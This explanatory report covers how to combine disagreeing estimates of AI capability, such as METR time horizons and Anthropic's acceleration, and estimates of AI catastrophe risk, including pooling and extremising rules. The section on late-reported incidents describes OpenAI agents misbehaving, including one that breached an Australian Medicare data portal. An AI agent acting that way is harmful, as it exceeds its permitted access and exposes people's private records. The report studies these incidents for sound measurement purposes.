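METR publishes a model's horizon estimate only once the model is public, so its record lags behind the models that companies have. Leaving out unreleased models can affect estimates of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated the company's acceleration at 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it included unreleased models.

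METR also skips some public models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent examples. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks because staff have to set up the AI model, complete about a thousand runs and check for cheating. METR prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI and doesn't promise to cover every important release.

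A reporting triangle can't fill these gaps, because a skipped AI model's horizon may never be measured. The newest models are the most likely to be missing, so the highest published horizon will usually be below the highest horizon of any existing model.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best AI models get nearly everything right. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. Leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on it since 2024, and differences that small could be due to chance.

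Under the ECI formula, a benchmark measures an AI model's capability less precisely as scores approach 100%. If a benchmark has a slope of 0.21 and scores near 50% have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, one such score gives a capability estimate with a standard error of about 1.9 ECI points. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary less near the top, but a score of 98% still gives an estimate with a standard error of about 6.8 points, because large differences in capability barely change scores in that range.

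Epoch AI therefore includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Even so, the upper limit of a leading model's capability is harder to estimate than the lower limit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 when it led the index, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it.

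Saturation has an even greater effect on time horizons. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so the horizons of the strongest models depend on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Barry showed this for Claude Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the 15% or so of tasks that are public lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine learning research tasks.
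- Other reasonable curve shapes lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Changing its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes lowered its horizon to 9 hours.

The last result is odd, since a better record should not give a worse estimate. It happens because a few failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to be shallow, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and so lowers the estimate. This would be very unlikely with plenty of tasks longer than 30 hours, because they would better determine the curve at long task lengths.

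METR now warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A measurement in that range is better treated as a lower limit than averaged with others.

### METR and Epoch AI since May 2026

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on 8 May 2026, together with the warning about 16 hours. Metavert noted that METR had logged no further update by 6 October, so the best-known series on AI progress had no new entries for about five months while companies kept releasing stronger models.

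On 20 November, METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff thought none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

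Epoch AI has also changed its index. The ECI started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and Epoch AI reported only 41 in June 2026. By September the index had 59 benchmarks and covered 264 AI models. One addition is EBR-bench, a complex board game that tests whether AI can learn from experience, which Epoch AI announced in July in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The 59 benchmarks also include METR's time horizons, so the two measures are not independent. In September the index's entry rule required four scores of any size, but Epoch AI has since tightened it.

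METR's longer tasks make a horizon of several days measurable in principle, but they raise the same question as the January change, which is whether new tasks have stretched the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with human time beyond the current range. Checking for a stretch requires testing old AI models on the new tasks. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models with results on both versions of the task set, compared with the seven available for the January change.

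## Combining AI capability estimates that disagree

In 2026, analysts disagreed about how capable one AI model was, when AI would reach a very long time horizon, and how fast one company's models were improving. In each case, the gap between the estimates was a poor measure of the uncertainty.

### The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's standard method gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours in April. Barry's March note for METR gives two lower estimates from the same test results. Using only the private tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and the lowest of the alternative curves gives about 35% less than the standard curve, or 7 hours 47 minutes.

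Horizons differ by ratios, so it is easiest to compare these numbers in doublings, using logarithms to base 2. If we treat METR's interval as normal on that scale, the standard deviation from the choice of tasks is

$$\sigma_{\text{tasks}} = \frac{\log_2 66 - \log_2 5}{2 \times 1.96} = 0.95$$

which is a variance of 0.90. The three estimates have a geometric mean of 8.8 hours and a variance around it of 0.105. The variance from task sampling is therefore almost nine times the variance between methods. The table shows what happens to the 95% range if a forecaster ignores this.

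| Basis of the range | 95% range in hours |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the three estimates only | 5.6 to 13.6 |
| Task sampling, with the three estimates treated as independent | 4.2 to 18 |
| METR's own interval | 5 to 66 |
| METR's interval, recentred on 8.8 hours and widened for disagreement | 3.3 to 51 |

Random-effects pooling would produce the second row. The three estimates are closer together than sampling error alone would usually put independent estimates, so pooling would estimate zero variance between methods and divide the sampling variance by three. But the estimates are close because they use nearly the same tasks. An unrepresentative set of tasks would bias all three, and averaging them would not remove the bias.

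METR's interval is also lopsided. It extends 2.5 doublings above 12 hours and only 1.3 below, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and there were few failures to show where its limit is. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. The variance from task sampling is 15 times the variance between methods on the upper side and four times on the lower side. Both alternative estimates are below 12 hours, so their disagreement provides no information about the upper side, where most of the uncertainty is.

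The last row of the table keeps this asymmetry by adding the variance between methods to each side separately. This counts some uncertainty twice, because the private-task and standard estimates differ in their choice of tasks, a source of uncertainty that METR's interval already covers. It also assumes that the other methods have intervals as wide as METR's. This distribution gives a 25% chance that the horizon exceeds 16 hours, above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. That probability is more useful than the upper limit of 51 hours, which depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

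Barry also corrected four of the curves for errors in the human completion times. The curves gave estimates of about 8 to 12 hours before the correction and 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The estimates came to agree because they all received the same correction, and its size is very uncertain.

Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best, and its uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours. This is some evidence for a centre below 12 hours, but no such test can check the curves beyond 30 hours, because no task is longer than that.

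### When AI will reach a 125-year horizon

Forecasts of distant horizons also require extending a trend. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, compares four ways that the ability of AI models could grow with release date. It gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long the task takes humans. All four growth patterns fit the past data about equally well, but they give very different dates for when the 50% horizon will reach 125 years, a level that the reanalysis connects with the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated coding.

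| Growth in ability | Mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (horizons double at a steady rate) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic (doublings speed up) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law (doublings may speed up or slow down) | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating (ability levels off) | almost never | – |

If a working year has 2,000 hours, 125 years is about 14 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon. In version 1.1 of METR's data, the horizon rose by fewer than eight doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6.

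The next table shows the linear and quadratic forecasts pooled with equal weights. To get a full distribution for each forecast, we assume a shifted lognormal that matches its published mean and interval.

| Rule | Median | 95% interval | Chance before 2030 | Chance during 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | August 2031 | September 2028 to August 2033 | 29% | 14% |
| Quantile averaging | March 2031 | January 2030 to January 2033 | 2.5% | 43% |
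| Logarithmic pool | February 2032 | October 2030 to October 2033 | under 0.1% | 38% |

The medians are less than a year apart, but the chance of a crossing before 2030 ranges from nearly a third to almost nothing. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool both put a lot of probability on 2031, although the linear forecast gives that year only 18% and the quadratic one 10%. Those rules treat the two forecasts as approximations of a single trend between them. But growth in ability is either speeding up or it isn't, so the forecasts are alternatives, and the linear pool is the better choice here.

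The linear pool can also include the saturating curve. With equal weights on all four shapes, it gives about a 24% chance that AI crosses the threshold before 2030 and a 25% chance that it never does. Quantile averaging doesn't work here because it would require averaging dates with "never".

The result still depends on the weights. The quadratic and power-law curves both describe accelerating growth in this data, so equal weights give acceleration half the total. Treating them as one group and giving a third each to steady, accelerating and saturating growth lowers the chance of a crossing before 2030 to 16%. Past fit can't determine the weights, because the shapes' total logarithmic scores differ by at most about 6 points, which is no real difference according to the reanalysis. The exponential weighting formula would still turn a 6-point gap into odds of 400 to 1, producing a confident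 forecast from a negligible difference in fit.

In the comments on the reanalysis, METR staff pointed out that their data go back to 2019 and guessed that the full record would favour steady growth or a slight acceleration. A refit to all the available data still left the shapes within 3 points of each other. These weights are therefore mostly a judgement about the future, and a forecaster should publish them with the result.

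Pooling the four shapes doesn't remove errors they share. All four treat the human completion times as known, so all the intervals are too narrow, as stated in the reanalysis.

Estimates of an "80% horizon" can also differ because they measure different quantities, and averaging them would mix those quantities. The term can mean the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty, or the task length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Hard tasks lower the second figure. For what was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gives about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own figure is 42 minutes. With linear growth, the choice of definition moves the forecast date of a 125-year horizon at 80% success from December 2032 to August 2034.

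### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic had to combine much more varied evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research.

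METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Thezvi quotes this summary at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure comes from judgement rather than a formula. METR attributes it to most of the staff on the project and mentions considerable disagreement within the team, in text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

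The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

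Here the choice of method matters more than sampling error, the reverse of the Opus 4.6 case. Measured in doublings, the published interval corresponds to a variance of 0.05. If the alternative results are spread evenly between 1.1 and 2.9 on a logarithmic scale, their variance is 0.16, about three times as large. Adding the two variances gives an 80% interval from 1.3 to 2.9, close to METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR attached no probability to its range, so the match doesn't confirm either range, but it shows that the published 95% interval was too narrow to use on its own.

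METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of models can affect any such trend. Epoch AI tests for this in its work on acceleration by fitting eight growth shapes to data selected in four ways, and its broad conclusions held for all four selections.

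Employees gave a much higher estimate. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of the whole company. Combining the poll figure with 1.9 and 1.4 in a geometric mean would give 3.2, above the top of METR's range.

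A large individual gain can coincide with a much smaller overall one. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes about half as long. The average should therefore exclude the polls unless someone first converts them to the same target as the other estimates, and nobody outside Anthropic has the data to do that reliably.

METR also had earlier reasons to distrust self-reports. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own experiments with software developers have found much smaller effects than self-reports suggest, although these results are also hard to interpret. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, but both 95% intervals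 included no change. The later round left out some of the developers and tasks that may benefit most from AI, so the true gain could be larger.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. METR also said the acceleration could be smaller than it estimated if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, or if an index of easily checked tasks overstates the gains. It could be larger if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index understates improvements in real use.

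### What the redactions mean for weighting

Readers can check only part of this reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that omitting them made METR's work harder to check.

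An outside forecaster can still use METR's judgement, since METR's staff saw more than anyone else outside the company. But that judgement doesn't independently confirm the index estimate of 1.9, because METR used the estimate to reach it. The earlier figure of 1.7 from Anthropic's technical documentation isn't independent either, because METR's 1.9 updates it. All of these figures depend on records that Anthropic supplied, so together they amount to one source with a fairly wide interval. Press reports of the study add no evidence.

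The redactions also make it hard to judge claims about thresholds. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distribution above, centred on 1.9, gives about a 44% chance that capabilities are improving more than twice as fast as before. The speed-up from AI is a related but different quantity, but for both, a probability is more informative than saying whether the estimate is above or below 2.

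### Benchmarks against workplace evidence

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects that all such estimates rely on benchmarks, and that AI does much worse on actual research. He calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. At METR's recent doubling time, a gap of that size equals almost two years of progress.

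Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled person would take, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates refer to such experts, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four. But this conversion is uncertain, and the tasks also differ. Work inside a company often lacks a clear goal or an automatic check, whereas the tasks in version 1.1 of METR's test are well defined and scored by a program.

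Naam also argues that workplace horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts imply. OpenAI's data support this at one success rate but not at another. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave its agents' estimated success rates on research tasks of different lengths. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the two groups' typical task lengths.

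| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend of 131 days. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in the same seven months, because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve. These figures are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which lie far outside the range of the data. Still, how rapid progress appears depends heavily on which horizon is used.

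Success rates also vary by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that serve its models. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed the tasks they assign as the agents improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If researchers assign harder tasks each month, the measured success rate will understate progress.

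According to the same news report, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate. That is 17% faster, far from a doubling. However, the two periods overlap, so the comparison understates any acceleration, and the figure is for OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

Naam suggests other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. The company had been behind its competitors and partly caught up, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute.

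Slow workplace gains weaken the case for applying the factor of two to AI's usefulness in general. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and called the link to broader work uncertain. A forecaster should therefore publish benchmark and workplace estimates separately. Averaging a benchmark horizon of several hours with a workplace horizon of 16 minutes would give a figure that describes neither benchmark nor workplace performance.

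### Producing a monthly estimate

Someone who wants to publish a capability estimate every month could proceed as follows.

1. Fix the target. It should name the quantity, the success rate, the version of the tasks, the group of AI models and the vintage that will count as final. An example is the 80% horizon of the strongest public model on the last day of the month, on a named version of METR's tasks, as published six months later. The version matters all the more since Kinniment and colleagues brought out METR's November update, with its longer tasks.
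2. Record vintages. Save every figure with its interval, its publication date, and the release date of the AI model it describes. If the target is the strongest current model, the estimate has to allow for growth between measurements. The five-month gap in METR's series, for example, was long enough for about 1.2 doublings at its earlier pace.
3. Group sources by origin. METR's judgement on Anthropic, the AECI estimate and Anthropic's own figures belong in one group. Estimates derived from others belong with their source. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, for example, used Anthropic's index to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's chart later showed about 4 hours. A conversion of this kind adds error as well as repeating evidence.
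4. Pool within each group and then across groups. Start with equal weights, since there are too few final values to learn better ones, and use a linear pool for groups that disagree about something like steady or accelerating growth. Estimates that can't be converted to the target should appear beside the result, not in it.
5. Add a floor for shared error. Past revisions provide a rough size. In January 2026, METR's change of tasks moved the horizons of seven AI models by a typical 0.60 doublings, or 0.35 for the five newest. With the smaller figure as a minimum standard deviation, a 95% interval always extends at least a factor of 1.6 in each direction. The floor prevents several analyses of the same tasks from producing a very narrow interval, but it should replace part of the task-sampling error rather than add to it in full, since a change of tasks causes both.
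6. Log revisions by cause. METR's March correction of its curve fitting lowered old estimates without any change in the AI models. Adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 by changing which models it covered. Neither revision means that progress sped up or slowed down that month. A forecaster who records the cause can leave such changes out when testing for over-reaction, and can use the corrections to improve the floor.

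If a month passes without relevant new evidence, the capability estimate for a fixed AI model should stay the same. But the estimate for whichever model is currently strongest should rise with the expected trend, and its range should widen somewhat, because nobody has yet tested the newest models.

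## Combining estimates of AI risk

Most estimates of AI risk are single probabilities, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. They can differ by a factor of 100 or more, and few will resolve soon, so the choice of pooling rule affects the result more than it did for growth or hospital admissions.

### Pooling single probabilities

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is 7.0% and the median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

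$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The odds are 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. Their geometric mean is 0.0136, which corresponds to a probability of 1.3%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows that this probability equals the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to 1. It is therefore the logarithmic pool for an event with two outcomes, just as the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is the linear pool.

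Taking the mean treats the three forecasts as competing accounts, each with a one-in-three chance of being right. The highest forecast contributes 6.7 of the mean's 7.0 percentage points, and reducing the lowest from 0.1% to 0.001% would barely change the result. The same reduction would lower the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 0.3%, so that method makes sense only if forecasters can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Using the median assumes that extreme forecasts are mostly mistakes, and the result stays at 1% however extreme the highest and lowest forecasts get.

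The choice of method hardly matters for events of middling probability. Forecasts of 30%, 50% and 60% have a mean of 46.7%, a geometric mean of odds of 46.3% and a median of 50%. For rare events the results can differ by a factor of five, as in the first example, and that difference can change decisions if the event is severe. A precaution that removes the risk and costs 3% of the damage a catastrophe is expected to cause is worth buying if the catastrophe has a 7% probability, but not if it has a 1.3% probability.

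### Extremising

Extremising pushes a pooled probability away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)^{a}$$

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two reasons Baron and colleagues identified in 2014 for moving a combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Forecasters' probabilities tend to be squeezed towards the middle because the scale ends at 0 and 1, and each forecaster may know something the others don't.

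To see how the second reason works, suppose two forecasters start at 50% and each reaches 70% after seeing different evidence. Each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together, the evidence multiplies them by 49/9, which gives 84%, but the mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds both give 70%. Setting $a$ = 2 gives the right answer. If both had seen the same evidence, 70% would be right and $a$ should be 1. The right amount of extremising therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

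Forecasters seldom start at 50% for rare events. Suppose two forecasters both start at 1%, and different evidence raises each of them to 5%. Each has multiplied the odds by 5.2, so someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 22%. Extremising away from 50% with $a$ = 2 would lower the forecast to 0.3%. In the example with three forecasters, it would lower 1.3% to 0.02%. Extremising should move the probability away from the shared starting point rather than from 50%, but there is no agreed starting point for an AI catastrophe.

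When there are past outcomes to learn from, a regression can find both the starting point and the strength of the correction:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = b + a\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

*AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, recommends adjustments of this kind for AI forecasters. In the tournament it covers, 86% of the winners also combined several forecasts. But tournament questions resolve within months, whereas catastrophe forecasts have no outcomes from which to estimate $a$ and $b$.

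Extremising also does harm if the forecasts are already overconfident. Douven asked 15 language models for probabilities on 94 yes-or-no questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models' mean forecast scored 0.313, their median scored 0.343, and their geometric mean of odds did worse than both, so all three did worse than always answering 50%. A regression fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241, barely better than 50%. The models had no access to search, so these scores are weak evidence about current AI forecasters, but they are a reason not to extremise by default.

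### Forecasts from a tournament and an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. According to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute, after four stages of exchanging arguments, the experts still thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than the superforecasters did. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

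The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began with 339 experts and also surveys superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall forecasts and those of four AI models. All figures below are medians.

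| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

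The rows for 2022 and 2026 come from different people, so they don't show that experts have become less worried.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions have resolved, and AI progress was faster than both groups expected. In 2025 the institute checked four of them, three on benchmark scores and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This favours the experts on AI progress, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can underestimate AI progress and still be right about how dangerous AI is.

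The 2026 panel may also be under-reacting to new evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of more than 3 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. People who had also taken part nine months earlier raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters about twice as much as experts, but one revision isn't enough to show under-reaction.

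The two progress scenarios help separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. A user can pool the conditional forecasts and apply their own scenario weights. Someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely would get 3% for 2050, and someone who gives rapid progress 80% would get 4.2%. These figures are approximate because they leave out everything between the two scenarios, and because medians don't combine exactly as one person's probabilities do.

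Definitions affect the numbers even more than scenarios do. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, 31 times their 2% for a catastrophe. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a survey of 272 experts, likewise found probabilities above 10% for a catastrophe with a much lower threshold than 10% of humanity. Estimates for these smaller events can't be pooled with the panel's 2%.

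Forecasts for different time periods also need to be converted to the same period. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate from 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities in biology. If the yearly risk stays constant, that is 3% and 14% over ten years.

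### What persistent disagreement shows

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between people and about half to the uncertainty each person states. The linear pool's variance splits into the same two parts. More discussion might reduce the disagreement, and the institute has tested whether it does.

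The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group consisted of experts in the field, and the sceptical group mainly of superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. Neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about 1.

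Part of the gap came from the definition. When the question was whether more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, which reduced the ratio between them from 167 to 32. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity in some way. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly the harm would come and how complete it would be.

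*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how people with similar training in the same organisation often look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about when AI will match humans at most work. New data won't settle such a dispute quickly if both sides expect the same data.

A decade without a catastrophe won't settle the disagreement either. If the concerned group's 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 97% on their view and almost 100% on the sceptics'. Someone who began by giving the two groups equal credence would then give the concerned group 49% and the sceptics 51%.

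The mean of the two forecasts, 0.12% and 20%, is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. A user who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right should use 10% for a decision that has to be made now. If they later learned which group was right, their probability would move to 0.12% or 20%. Those two figures are not the ends of an interval around the 10%, because the event will either happen or not. Anyone who publishes the 10% should also publish both groups' forecasts, because it comes almost entirely from the 20% forecast.

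Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to using such estimates at all, because no validated method produced them. A 10% estimate of AI risk is indeed far less well supported than a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. But a government that ignores these estimates still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and its decision will imply some view of the risk. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, which doesn't require a precise probability.

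Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees more promise in forecasting smaller losses of money or life, which are observable and may be informative about larger risks. This works only if small and large harms have similar causes and the small ones can be counted reliably.

### Incidents that become public late

Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that evidence on AI's risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Incident reports, for example, can come months after the incident. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI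 crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), so a government count made in August would have left it out.

The list shows fewer incidents after June, which could mean that incidents became rarer or that some have not been published yet. As with the reporting triangle, the correction is to divide each month's count by the share of cases that usually become public in the time that has passed since that month.

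The table is only an illustration. The total of 19 is real, but both the split by month and the shares are invented.

| Month of incident | Cases public by mid-October | Assumed share public by then | Estimated final count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 7 | 90% | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| June | 6 | 80% | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| July | 3 | 50% | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| August | 2 | 25% | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| September | 1 | 10% | 10.0 | 9.5 |

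The raw counts fall steeply, while the corrected ones rise slightly after July. But the September estimate of 10 is based on a single case, and its standard deviation is nearly as large as the estimate. Both figures assume the 10% share is exactly right. If it were 20%, the estimate would be 5.

With real data, the main problem would be estimating the shares. A share of 50% estimated from ten past cases has a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 19 cases spread over several months are too few to estimate five different shares. The formula also assumes that cases become public independently of each other, but OpenAI has released them in batches, and a batch of four can double a month's count at once.

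Selection bias is harder to correct than a small number of cases. A company chooses which cases to publish, and it can only publish those it has noticed. A correction for reporting delays leaves out incidents that never become public, just as the mpox nowcast left out patients with no recorded date of first symptoms. The count may also rise because the company monitors agents better or because more people use them, so a rate per million tasks would be more informative.

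New laws will shorten some of the delays. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Reports to a state office aren't necessarily public, and the laws cover only critical incidents. But if they speed up publication, shares estimated from 2026 data will be too low for 2027, and counts corrected with them will be too high.

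### AI systems as frequent forecasters

Expert panels take weeks to survey, but AI models can forecast as often as needed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has published AI models' estimates since September 2026. Every week, four models each do their own web research and then give their probabilities, and AIRO publishes the unweighted median.

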